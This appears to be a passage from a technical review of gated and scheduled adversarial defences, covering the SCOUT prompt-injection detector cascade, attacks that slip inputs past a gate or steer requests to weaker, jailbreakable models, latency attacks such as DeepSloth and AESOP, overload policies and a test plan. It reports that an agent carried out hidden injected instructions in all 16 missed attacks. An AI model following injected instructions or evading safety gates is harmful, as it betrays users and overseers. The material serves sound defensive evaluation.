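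The main test, SCOUT-450, contains 255 attacks and 195 harmless inputs. The fixed cascade in the table uses the same detectors, but it has all the fast ones vote and doesn't use predictions.

| System | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs accepted | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on every input | 11.8% | 97.9% | 656 s |
| Fixed cascade | 9.0% | 93.3% | 463 s |
| SCOUT | 6.3% | 92.8% | 395 s |

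SCOUT reduced total time by 40 per cent compared with running GPT-4o on every input. The fixed cascade had already saved 29 per cent, so the prediction step accounts for about a quarter of the saving. The prediction step helped detection more, as SCOUT missed 16 attacks while the fixed cascade missed 23. However, SCOUT raised more false alarms than GPT-4o, blocking 14 of the 195 harmless inputs while GPT-4o blocked four. The benchmark is deliberately difficult, but a false positive rate near 7 per cent would be far too high for a service with few attacks.

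The time saved also doesn't measure the compute saved, because GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's servers while SCOUT's predictor and fast detectors run on a local GPU. The predictor generates a short explanation and a prediction for each of the eight detectors, so it uses far more compute than an activation probe. Zhang and colleagues count the predictor's time, but they don't compare total compute or include the undefended model in the comparison. A team that pays per call to an outside judge would benefit more from SCOUT than one that runs every model on its own hardware.

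The researchers chose SCOUT's settings on SCOUT-450, so three other benchmarks of 1,000 inputs each provide a fairer test. The next table lists GPT-4o's result before SCOUT's.

| Benchmark | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs accepted | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 4.4 → 2.6% | 83.2 → 96.8% | 1,654 → 309 s |
| IPI | 14.4 → 12.8% | 95.0 → 93.0% | 1,504 → 915 s |
| IHEval | 0.8 → 13.8% | 62.6 → 82.6% | 1,476 → 524 s |

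On BIPIA, SCOUT was better on every measure and took less than a fifth of the time. IHEval uses a different type of attack, in which sources of different authority give conflicting instructions, and most of the fast detectors did little better than chance on it. SCOUT still cut the time by 64 per cent, but it missed 17 times as many attacks as GPT-4o.

Zhang and colleagues gave an AI agent with simulated tools the attacks that SCOUT had wrongly accepted on SCOUT-450, and the agent carried out the hidden instruction in all 16 cases.

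SCOUT's time predictions could be useful even to teams that choose another design. On SCOUT-450, the predicted total was within 2.5 per cent of the actual time, so an operator can choose, without labelled data, a threshold to fit a time budget. The prediction depends on future inputs resembling the examples. Zhang and colleagues did not test attackers who target the router, such as by making an input resemble examples on which a weak detector happened to be right.

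## Testing the schedule against an attacker who knows it

An attacker can exploit a schedule in two ways. They can craft an input that looks ordinary to the gate, so that the strong defence never runs on it, or they can exhaust the system's capacity by sending many inputs that trigger the strong defence. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) describes both attacks for cascades of language models. An attacker can steer a request towards a weaker model that is easier to jailbreak, or keep forcing the system to use its most expensive model, which at scale resembles a denial-of-service attack. *RerouteGuard* (2026), which studies routers that choose between a strong and a weak model, calls these failures quality hijacking and cost escalation.

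### Inputs that look ordinary to the gate

An adaptive attacker has to fool the classifier and keep the gate's score below the threshold. The gate adds protection only if an alteration that does both is much harder to find than one that just fools the classifier.

A gate's detection rate can vary widely with the attack. In *False Floors* (2026), a study of safety routing between language models, one model flagged 99 to 100 per cent of attacks from each of three templates, 45 per cent from a fourth and 6.7 per cent from a fifth. Attacks from the fifth template also succeeded most often. If that model were the gate, the whole system could detect at most 6.7 per cent of those attacks.

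A gate that relies on the classifier's confidence can fail even against an attacker who ignores the gate. *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) studied multi-exit networks, which work like a cascade inside a single model. They have small classifiers attached to their intermediate layers and stop as soon as one of them is confident enough. Efficacy measures how early images leave the network, and is near 1 if most leave very early and 0 if none do. A version of PGD that targets all the exits cut a ResNet-56's accuracy from 87 to 1 per cent, but raised its efficacy from 0.52 to 0.82. The attack produced wrong answers with high confidence, so the network stopped sooner.

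### How distorted images change deferral

Routing can also go wrong without an attacker. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested a cascade of two image classifiers. A small network classifies the image if its confidence is at least 0.7. Otherwise, the image goes to a larger network, a ResNet-18. They trained both on clean images, then tested them on images with noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion at five strengths. They also used 30-frame sequences in which the distortion grows gradually.

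| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 92.2% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy with the strongest noise | about 38% | about 10% |
| Accuracy with gradual distortion | 80–85% | 51–59% |
| Deferred, clean images | 50.5% | 78.7% |
| Deferred, gradual distortion | 34–39% | 59–62% |

The cascade failed for different reasons in different tests. With mild noise on CIFAR-10, the large model was still right 84 per cent of the time and the small one 67 per cent, but the small model's confidence no longer showed which images needed the large one. Mitra and colleagues estimate that this lost about 19 points of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, severe noise reduced both models' accuracy to less than 10 per cent, so passing an image to the large model could hardly help.

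Gradual distortion caused the failure that is hardest to notice. As the small model became less reliable, the cascade deferred fewer images and changed its answers less often from frame to frame. An operator who monitored only compute and stability would see both improve while accuracy fell by 7 to 23 points.

These distortions were not designed to fool the cascade, so an attacker could probably do more damage. The study is weaker evidence on energy. Mitra and colleagues report a tenfold saving on CIFAR-100, but a cascade that defers 78.7 per cent of images can save at most about 21 per cent of the large model's compute. Their figures also give the cascade lower emissions than the small model alone.

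### The peak that a gated defence needs

In the earlier example, the gate takes 0.1 passes, the expensive layer takes four, and the gate wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean inputs. The same compute formula gives the overhead ratio for any share of attacks. The table compares attacks designed without regard to the gate, attacks that evade it as well as the fifth template did, and inputs designed to trigger it.

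| Attack share | Ignore the gate (95% flagged) | Evade it (6.7% flagged) | Trigger it (100% flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.30x | 1.30x | 1.30x |
| 10% | 1.66x | 1.31x | 1.68x |
| 50% | 3.10x | 1.33x | 3.20x |
| 100% | 4.90x | 1.37x | 5.10x |

An attacker who only wants to use up compute can push the ratio to 5.10x, slightly above the 5x of an always-on defence. Evasion hardly changes the ratio, so measuring compute won't reveal evasion.

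Lowering average compute therefore doesn't lower the peak a team must provide for. If the team owns its hardware, it has to buy enough for about 5x or decide in advance what to do when capacity runs out. If it rents, it can add capacity during an attack, but the attacker can then drive up its bill.

An attacker can overload a system sized for average traffic with relatively few inputs. Suppose the system receives 1,000 clean inputs per second, which need 1,300 passes, and has capacity for 2,000. Each input designed to trigger the gate takes 5.1 passes, so 137 of them per second, or 12 per cent of all traffic, use up the remaining 700. An undefended model with the same proportion of spare capacity could handle 538 extra inputs per second.

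A better gate widens the gap between average and peak compute. With a 20-pass purifier and almost no attacks, lowering the false positive rate from 5 to 1 per cent cuts the average from 2.1x to 1.3x. The peak stays at 21.1x, so the ratio of peak to average rises from 10 to 16.

### Slowing down early-exit networks

Hong and colleagues showed in the same study that small alterations to an image can force it through the whole network. Their attack, DeepSloth, pushes the output of every internal classifier towards equal probabilities for all classes, so no classifier's confidence is high enough for an early exit. The attack reduced efficacy on CIFAR-10 from 0.77 to 0.01 for a network based on VGG-16, and from 0.89 to 0.06 for MSDNet, a network designed with early exits.

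The effect on latency depended on where the layers ran. In one test, the first part of MSDNet ran on a small device and sent only uncertain images to the cloud. Under attack, the share of CIFAR-10 images it sent rose from 5 to 96 per cent, and average latency rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder data set, the device already sent 67 per cent of images, so latency rose only from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds. (The abstract's figure of 1.5 to 5 times appears to compare the added delay with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each image. The latency itself rose about 22-fold on CIFAR-10.)

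The threat is limited because making one altered image takes several forward and backward passes through the network, which is more work than the attack causes the victim. The attack is more worthwhile if it also causes network delays or if the attacker can reuse one pattern. A single pattern for all images reduced efficacy by only 3 to 21 per cent, and one for all images of a class by 8 to 50 per cent.

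The attacker doesn't always need access to the target. Images made against MSDNet reduced the VGG-16 network's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, though images made against VGG-16 barely affected MSDNet. A slowdown also doesn't have to cause errors. One version of DeepSloth reduced efficacy to 0.02 but left accuracy at 81 per cent, so checking the answers might not reveal the attack.

Adversarial training gave partial protection against DeepSloth. Networks trained on PGD attacks kept an efficacy of about 0.32 under DeepSloth, compared with 0.01 without the training. But their efficacy on clean images fell from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61, so early exits saved less computation even without an attack. Their clean accuracy also fell, from 89 to 72 per cent. Hong and colleagues suggest flagging users whose inputs miss the early exits unusually often.

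A gate that relies on agreement between exits instead of confidence has a similar weakness. Some language networks stop once several consecutive exits give the same answer. *Energy-Latency Attacks* describes SAME, an adaptation of DeepSloth that makes neighbouring exits disagree, so the count of matching answers keeps returning to zero.

### AESOP and the most expensive path

*AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of attack to pipelines of several models. In its traffic-monitoring pipeline, an object detector sends each person it finds to a face recogniser and each car to a licence plate reader. Reading a plate takes about 332 billion operations, some 32 times as many as recognising a face. AESOP ranks the paths by how much computation an attacker could add to them. It then alters the image so that the detector reports many non-existent objects of the type sent down the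 path that takes the most computation.

Across five pipelines, the attack raised compute by up to 2,407 times and latency by up to 419 times. The strongest attack that targeted only the detector raised compute by at most 117 times. When Li and colleagues had no access to the target detector and made the images using a similar one, compute still rose by 3.6 to 58 times.

The highest figures should be treated with some caution because these five pipelines used untrained models. The results for the traffic pipeline are also inconsistent. In the main comparison, compute rose 329-fold and latency 303-fold, nearly matching the ablation's results for targeting people, the path that used less compute. Targeting cars raised compute 983-fold but latency only 87-fold. The path that used the most compute was therefore not the slowest, probably because the GPU handled a few large jobs more efficiently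 than many small ones.

A version of the traffic pipeline with trained models gives more useful evidence. When every image was an attack, throughput fell from 0.578 to 0.006 images per second. The number of plate readings for ten images rose from 6 to 9,315, and 99th-percentile latency rose from under 5 seconds to more than 15 minutes.

Li and colleagues then tested several defences with different shares of attacked images. The table gives throughput in images per second. The mixed tests used 100 images each, and their throughput without attacks or defences was 0.662.

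| Defence | 1% attacked | 5% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.319 | 0.071 | 0.037 | 0.006 |
| Random noise added to the image | 0.579 | 0.337 | 0.160 | 0.047 |
| Smoothing | 0.523 | 0.356 | 0.183 | 0.020 |
| Trained input filter | 0.523 | 0.292 | 0.175 | 0.019 |
| Batches of 16, higher confidence threshold | 0.686 | 0.216 | 0.111 | 0.018 |

Attacking one image in 100 halved throughput. Noise and smoothing removed many of the false objects, but at that attack rate the plate reader still ran four to six times as often as normal. Raising the confidence threshold helped little because the attack produces false objects with high confidence. Batching made each plate reading faster but did not reduce the number of readings. With batching, throughput at a 1 per cent attack rate was higher than the figure for clean images, but that figure comes from a system without batching.

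The filter's average at 1 per cent combines two very different outcomes. In three of five runs, the filter caught the single attacked image and throughput was normal. In the other two, it missed the image and throughput fell to 0.30.

Li and colleagues also limited the queues between models to 100 items and discarded any excess. With every image attacked, throughput recovered to between 50 and 69 per cent of normal, but the system dropped 96.1 to 96.7 per cent of detections. They warn that a traffic monitor would miss a similar share of real vehicles. That is plausible, since the queue discards real and false detections alike, but they didn't count lost vehicles or test the queue limit with a smaller share of images attacked.

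These defences changed the image, filtered it, or handled the work differently after the detector had created it. None of them controlled how much work was sent to each path, so the weakness remained.

The increases of several hundred times don't apply to a gated image classifier, because one image triggers the compute-heavy layer at most once. This limits the ratio to 5.1x in the example. A defence that purified every detected object separately would have no such limit, so it would need a cap on the number of objects per image.

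### Training a detector to resist latency attacks

Training a detector can reduce the number of false objects that reach the rest of the pipeline. *Can't Slow Me Down* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trains object detectors against attacks on non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes around the same object. This step compares boxes with one another, so when there are many boxes, its running time grows roughly with the square of their number.

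Their method, Underload, connects training to the hardware. For C candidate boxes, the detector meets its time limit if

α · C² ÷ S + β · C ÷ B < T − T_backbone

where S is the speed at which the GPU compares boxes, B the memory bandwidth between GPU and CPU, and α and β are scaling factors. T is the time allowed per image, for example 33.3 milliseconds for 30 images per second, and T_backbone is the time the main network takes. Solving for C gives the largest number of boxes that the device can handle. The researchers then train the detector on altered images until the expected number of boxes falls below this limit. They alter mainly the background, where false objects are easiest to create.

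On a Jetson Orin NX, a small GPU board, the defence brought the speed under attack back up from 13 to 43 images per second. The next table gives the YOLOv5s detector's mean average precision, a measure of accuracy, on a general data set (PASCAL-VOC) and on driving scenes (BDD).

| | Standard training | Underload |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC, clean | 73.3% | 68.9% |
| PASCAL-VOC, under the Overload attack | 4.5% | 53.3% |
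| BDD, clean | 50.7% | 34.6% |

Clean accuracy fell moderately on PASCAL-VOC but by 16 points on BDD, where small vehicles leave a lot of background to attack. Since the limit depends on the device, a detector trained for a fast board may need retraining for a slower one. Wang and colleagues tested three existing attacks, and an attack designed around the emphasis on backgrounds might do better. The results are still a good reason to reduce amplification at its source, because a queue limit discards work only after the detector has created it.

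### What to do when capacity runs out

Li and colleagues propose a compute budget for each path, a check for unusual changes in how much traffic each path receives, and a rule that only sufficiently trusted inputs may use a path that needs a lot of compute. They didn't test any of these. A budget doesn't determine what should happen to inputs that exceed it.

Suppose the earlier system, with capacity for 2,000 passes per second, receives 1,000 clean inputs and 200 inputs designed to trigger the gate each second. The classifier and gate use 1,320 passes, leaving 680 to run the expensive layer on 170 inputs. The gate flags 250 inputs, 50 of them clean, so 80 flagged inputs per second exceed capacity.

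| Choice | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Drop the excess at random | 16 clean inputs per second get no answer |
| Delay it | The queue grows by 80 per second; after a minute, a new flagged input waits about 28 seconds |
| Admit it unchecked | 64 attacker-made inputs per second skip the expensive layer |
| Give the expensive layer priority | About 14% of all inputs can't start on time, including some 140 clean ones per second |

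Admitting the excess unchecked is the most dangerous choice for a security system, because an attacker can evade the check by flooding the gate with harmless inputs that look suspicious and sending the real attack among them. Dropping flagged inputs affects the fewest clean ones here, but most of the loss would fall on people whose inputs the gate often flags by mistake. Delay suits work without a deadline, if the attack ends before the queue grows too long. Priority protects inputs already in the compute-heavy layer, but it moves the shortage to everyone else.

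Limiting how often each user can trigger the compute-intensive layer could leave more capacity for other users. This works less well if the attacker has many accounts or if all inputs come from one camera. A defence that needs less compute could also handle the inputs that exceed the layer's capacity, but the system's robustness during overload would then depend on that defence.

### Sharing one processor between model and defence

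Priority matters most when the defence shares a processor with other models. *Time-Constrained Adversarial Defense in IoT Edge Devices through Kernel Tensor Decomposition* (Kim and Joo, 2022) studied this problem on a Jetson AGX Xavier board. The denoiser took 160.7 milliseconds per image and the classifier it protected, Inception-V3, took 86.3, so running both took about 2.9 times as long as running the classifier alone. A GPU normally runs work in the order it arrives, so other models could delay the denoiser further.

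eDenoizer changes both the network and the schedule. It replaces four large layers of the denoiser with smaller ones, which removes about 25 per cent of the computation and lowers accuracy by at most 1.78 points. It also divides each network into short jobs and puts them in a priority queue. The denoiser can start on the next image while the classifier works on the current one.

| Reduction in time per image | Denoiser and classifier only | With four other models running |
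|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 51.7% | 48.4% |
| Scheduling framework alone | 41.3% | 40.6% |
| Smaller layers alone | about 17% | about 13% |

Most of the saving comes from the scheduling framework. The priority queue was only about 6 per cent faster than an ordinary queue, so overlapping the jobs probably contributed much more. Part of the gain may also come from the software, since Kim and Joo wrote their framework in C++ and compared it with models running in PyTorch, which normally uses Python.

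If the saving applies to the full 247 milliseconds, the defended system takes about 119 milliseconds, or 1.4x the undefended classifier's original time. The denoiser still runs on every image, so an attacker can't increase its compute time by triggering a gate. Measurements on ordinary traffic therefore predict peak compute time better than they would for a gated defence.

In *DNNGuard* (2020), Wang, Hou and colleagues designed a chip that runs a classifier and an attack detector at the same time and moves resources between them as needed. In tests with six classifiers and three detectors, it was on average 1.42 times as fast as existing accelerators. This figure compares the chip with other chips, not with an undefended classifier, so it doesn't measure the defence's overhead. The same group later proposed a successor, sDNNGuard (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024).

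*DNNShield* (2022) does compare its defence with an undefended model. The defence detects attacks by running versions of the model with connections removed at random, and it varies how many it removes according to the model's confidence. The overhead was 15x to 25x on a GPU, and fell to between 1.53x and 2x only on a chip designed for the defence. A measurement of peak overhead should include inputs chosen to make detection as slow as possible.

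### A test plan

A test of a scheduled defence should use the thresholds, hardware and overload rule that the team intends to deploy. It is useful to compare the results with those of an always-on version and of the low-compute path alone. Comparison with the low-compute path can show whether escalation increases harm. In 12 of 13 cascades in *False Floors*, the low-compute model alone had a harm rate of zero, and escalation raised it by 0.27 points.

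1. Attack the gate and the defence together. Look for inputs that pass the gate and fool the classifier, and for inputs that the gate flags but the expensive layer fails to stop. Count an attack as successful if either route works.
2. Attack the cost separately. Look for inputs that use the most compute, including ones that still get the correct answer. Record the attacker's compute as well as the system's.
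3. Vary the attack share. Shares of 0, 0.1, 1, 10, 50 and 100 per cent cover both normal operation and the peak. Repeat the tests at low shares with different attacked inputs, and report every run, since a few inputs can decide the result.
4. Raise the number of inputs per second until capacity runs out. Report how many clean inputs the system drops or delays and how many flagged inputs it admits unchecked. Measure the attack success rate again during the overload.
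5. Report the mean, 95th-percentile and 99th-percentile latency at each attack share, separately for clean inputs. Include dropped inputs in the count, because leaving them out makes a failing system look fast.
6. State the worst-case cost of a single input in baseline passes, next to the average. For a pipeline, include the largest number of items that one input can create.
7. Test ordinary distortions such as noise and blur, and record the escalation rate along with accuracy. A fall in both can mean that the gate has stopped recognising difficult inputs.

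A router that learns from its own traffic needs further tests after each retraining. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that the router's past choices determine which examples it learns from, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. An attacker who sends many inputs and observes where they go may be able to influence the next version. Running every defence on a small random sample of traffic would give the team examples that the router didn't select.

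## Checking a published saving: 40 per cent less overhead at 95 per cent detection

Wen and colleagues write that many hybrids need two to five times the resources of a baseline model, and that their "optimized defense scheduling" removes 40 per cent of the overhead while still detecting 95 per cent of attacks. Each of the three figures has a different origin, and the text of the article doesn't connect any of them to a measured schedule. We therefore can't combine them to conclude that scheduling would reduce a 5x hybrid to 3.4x with little loss of protection.

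The system combines staged adversarial training with a runtime defence made up of a detector, a purifier and a weighted ensemble. Wen and colleagues train with the TRADES loss for five epochs in batches of 128 images.

### Where the two-to-five-times figure comes from

The only support for this range is a citation of a paper on intrusion detection, *Untargeted white-box adversarial attack with heuristic defence methods* (Roshan, Zafar and Ul Haque, 2024). In the 2023 preprint, they trained a small network, with hidden layers of 60, 40, 20 and 10 units, to separate malicious traffic from harmless traffic. They tried three defences against four adversarial attacks. The defences were adversarial training, Gaussian data augmentation (adding random noise to the data) and a high-confidence rule, which accepts only predictions with high confidence scores. They presented each defence separately and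 left hybrids to future work.

The paper reports accuracy, precision, recall and similar measures, but no running time, memory use or resource ratio. The closest it comes to a measure of compute is the length of training, which was 50 epochs for the original network and 100 for adversarial retraining, and this doesn't cover a hybrid or inference. Its only remark about compute, that the three defences are computationally efficient compared with certified ones, even weighs against the claimed saving.

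One of the three, the high-confidence rule, may have been a combination in practice. Adversarial training and the rule both raised accuracy against FGSM from 57.6 to 98.7 per cent, and they reached 71.6 and 71.5 per cent respectively against the C&W attack. A rule that only filters out uncertain predictions could hardly match retraining so closely, so it probably ran on the retrained network. The preprint gives no cost for it.

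Roshan (2026) later combined adversarial training with Gaussian augmentation in *A Multi-Model Hybrid Defense Approach Against White-box Adversarial Attacks*. Accuracy rose from 26.5 to 96.6 per cent under FGSM and from 49.6 to 89.2 per cent under C&W. The abstract gives no figure for compute overhead, and the paper appeared too late to be the basis for a 2025 claim. Both defences act mainly during training, so this hybrid should add little compute at inference.

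Elsewhere in their article, Wen and colleagues put the overhead of PGD training, hybrids and ensembles at 40 to 300 per cent, or 1.4x to 4x. The paper they cite for this is, judging by its title, about ensemble clustering, a way of grouping unlabelled data. Their example of an ensemble is the study by He and colleagues, who didn't measure compute. The range is also too low for ten-step PGD training, which takes about 11x.

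The two-to-five-times range still fits the pass counts for some small hybrids, but those counts depend on assumed component sizes, and neither range is a measurement.

### What the 40 per cent refers to

The phrase "optimized defense scheduling" occurs once in the running text, in the review of earlier work. Elsewhere, Wen and colleagues attribute the 40 per cent saving mainly to training. In their results section, they first compare it with PGD-based adversarial training and later describe it as a reduction in training overhead relative to PGD and TRADES. They say the saving comes from needing fewer iterative attack computations, which the defender runs only during training.

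A saving in training doesn't reduce the compute a hybrid uses at inference. The table shows how much the inference saving depends on which quantity falls by 40 per cent, for hybrids that start at 2x or 5x.

| What falls by 40 per cent | Hybrid at 2x | Hybrid at 5x |
|---|---|---|
| Extra inference compute | 1.6x | 3.4x |
| Total inference compute | 1.2x | 3.0x |
| Training compute only | 2.0x | 5.0x |

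The sentence about scheduling suggests the first row, but the results section fits the last.

The running text gives no training times, hardware or number of attack steps, so a reader can't recalculate the saving from it. For comparison, *Improving the Affordability of Robustness Training for DNNs* (Gupta, 2020) lists 1.1 hours of ordinary training and 6.8 hours of adversarial training for a ResNet-50, and 2.2 and 14.7 hours for a WideResNet-28x10. Cutting 40 per cent from the adversarial times would leave 4.1 and 8.8 hours, still about four times as long as ordinary training.

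The discussion of the results covers training losses, detection accuracy, statistical tests, and accuracy by data set and class, but not inference time or any ablation of the runtime layers. The text refers to an algorithm listing for the experimental procedure, but the only runtime rule it describes is the detector's threshold.

### Whether staged training could save 40 per cent

Training in stages is a plausible way to save compute. Wang (2021), in *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training*, proposed it partly for that purpose and reported better robustness than either single-step or multi-step training. But Jia (2022), in *LAS-AT*, argues that stages designed by hand need a lot of expertise and improve robustness only to a limited extent.

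Within an epoch, any saving has to come from fewer or smaller passes. Enlarging the perturbation in stages doesn't save compute by itself, because a ten-step attack takes the same compute whatever the size of the perturbation. Ten-step PGD training uses 11 passes, so a 40 per cent cut leaves 6.6. The TRADES loss uses two of those for the update, which leaves an average of 4.6 attack steps. Five epochs with 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10 steps would meet that average exactly, but Wen and colleagues describe stages that differ in the strength of the attack and don't mention the number of steps.

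They give two further reasons for the saving. One is that the model converges faster on small perturbations. They claim this reduces the time per epoch, but convergence doesn't affect that, though it could reduce the number of epochs. The other is Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and may therefore need fewer steps. Auto-PGD belongs to the AutoAttack test suite, where, according to Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), the untargeted variants are fast but less effective and the targeted ones are very effective but need a lot of compute. The saving would depend on the variant and the number of steps, and training on a weaker attack could make the model less robust.

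Multi-step PGD also uses a lot of compute, so savings measured against it look larger. Fast AT needs two passes per batch instead of 11, a saving of 82 per cent, though it risks catastrophic overfitting. A new method meant to reduce training compute should therefore be compared with single-step methods too.

### What the 95 per cent refers to

The paper calls the 95 per cent an attack detection rate when it makes the scheduling claim. Its results section instead gives the figure as the accuracy of anomaly detection, which rose from 86 per cent in the first epoch to 95 per cent in the fifth. Accuracy normally includes correct decisions on clean inputs, so two detectors with 95 per cent accuracy can detect very different shares of attacks.

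| Adversarial share of test set | Detection rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 1% | 95% |
| 50% | 99% | 9% | 95% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

The detector in the last row never flags anything. Wen and colleagues also mention a false positive rate below 5 per cent, which would rule out the second row, but they don't return to it when they discuss their results. The false positive rate matters more to a compute budget than the detection rate does.

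They also claim 95 per cent detection against adaptive attacks. They use "adaptive" for AutoAttack, which adjusts its own settings as it searches. An attack designed around this detector is different, and their discussion of the results doesn't describe one. Such an attack would be fairly easy to build, because the anomaly score depends only on the logits and an attacker with access to the model could add that score to the loss.

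### Robust accuracy after five epochs

Wen and colleagues report 66.5 per cent robust accuracy and 85.1 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. For comparison, the main CIFAR-10 list on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, uses AutoAttack with a permitted change of 8/255 per pixel value. The leading entries passed 73 per cent robust accuracy in 2024, using very large networks and a lot of synthetic training data. The five adversarially trained classifiers in the study by Croce and colleagues scored between 49.3 and 66.6 per cent.

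A score of 66.5 per cent would therefore not be a record, but it would be extraordinary after five epochs, because models at that level usually train for hundreds. The adversarial loss was also still falling, from 1.90 in the first epoch to 1.57 in the fifth. If the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, a value of 1.57 means the model typically gave the correct label a probability of only about 21 per cent, which suggests it was still early in training.

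The 66.5 per cent can't be compared directly with RobustBench results, because the running text omits the permitted perturbation size, the network and the attack used. The attack alone can make a large difference. On traffic signs, the same method scored 70.5 per cent under FGSM and 57.8 per cent under PGD.

The comparison with other defences has problems as well. Wen and colleagues list TRADES at 56.61 per cent, the same figure they quote for it in their literature review, so they may not have retrained it under their own conditions. The abstract claims a lead of 12 per cent over TRADES, but the two scores differ by 9.9 points, or 17 per cent in relative terms. Their lead over PGD training is only 1.1 points, and PGD's 65.41 per cent lies inside the confidence interval for their own method, 65.1 to 67.9 per cent. (A paired test can still find a difference in such a case, and theirs gave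 a p-value of 0.012.)

Two single-class results also look suspicious because they equal the overall results. Clean accuracy is 85.10 per cent both on pictures of cars and on all of CIFAR-10, and 89.20 per cent both on stop signs and on all traffic signs. The matches could be coincidences, or overall results may have been entered in the single-class table by mistake.

### What a runtime schedule might save

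The design allows for a schedule, since only flagged inputs need cleaning, and Wen and colleagues mention activating the defence components selectively. But they don't make clear whether the whole ensemble votes on every input or only on flagged ones, and the saving depends heavily on this.

Suppose, as earlier, that the system has three equal models, an autoencoder that takes half a pass and a detector that takes 0.05 of a pass. One model runs on the original image to supply the logits, and the detector flags 5 per cent of inputs.

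| Design | Average inference compute | Overhead removed |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer runs on every input | 4.55x | – |
| Autoencoder on flagged inputs, three models vote on all | 3.13x | 40% |
| Autoencoder and vote on flagged inputs only | 1.23x | 94% |

The second row matches the published 40 per cent only by coincidence, since its figure depends on assumed sizes. But it does mean that a 40 per cent runtime saving would be unremarkable for this kind of design, and the third row suggests that a good schedule could save much more. Gated systems with published measurements, such as Anthropic's classifier cascade, have cut the compute for their defence layers by more than 40 per cent.

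Randomised smoothing would raise the average to about 8.6x, even if only 5 per cent of inputs were flagged. This assumes that the system runs 50 noisy copies of each flagged input through all three models, which adds 150 passes per flagged input.

### Measurements that would establish the claim

Wen and colleagues offer their data on request. To show that scheduling removes 40 per cent of the overhead at 95 per cent detection, they or another team would need to report:

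1. The inference time of the undefended classifier, the always-on hybrid and the scheduled hybrid on the same hardware. The saving is the difference between the two hybrids divided by the always-on hybrid's overhead.
2. The exact schedule, including the threshold, the number of models, the number of noisy copies and the layers that run on unflagged inputs, together with the escalation rate on ordinary traffic.
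3. The detection rate and the false positive rate at that threshold, measured separately, under an attack that targets the detector and the classifier together.
4. The robust accuracy of the whole system at a stated perturbation size, with a clear rule for counting flagged inputs. Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji, in *Adversarial Defense via Anomaly Detection and Image Purification*, use a similar combination of detector and autoencoder on CIFAR-10. They evaluate the detection rate, the classifier's accuracy and the success rate of the combined defence as three separate measures.
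5. The GPU-hours that staged training and PGD training each need to reach the same robust accuracy, with the number of epochs and attack steps for both. Two further runs, one with stages but ordinary PGD and one with Auto-PGD but no stages, would show where any training saving comes from.
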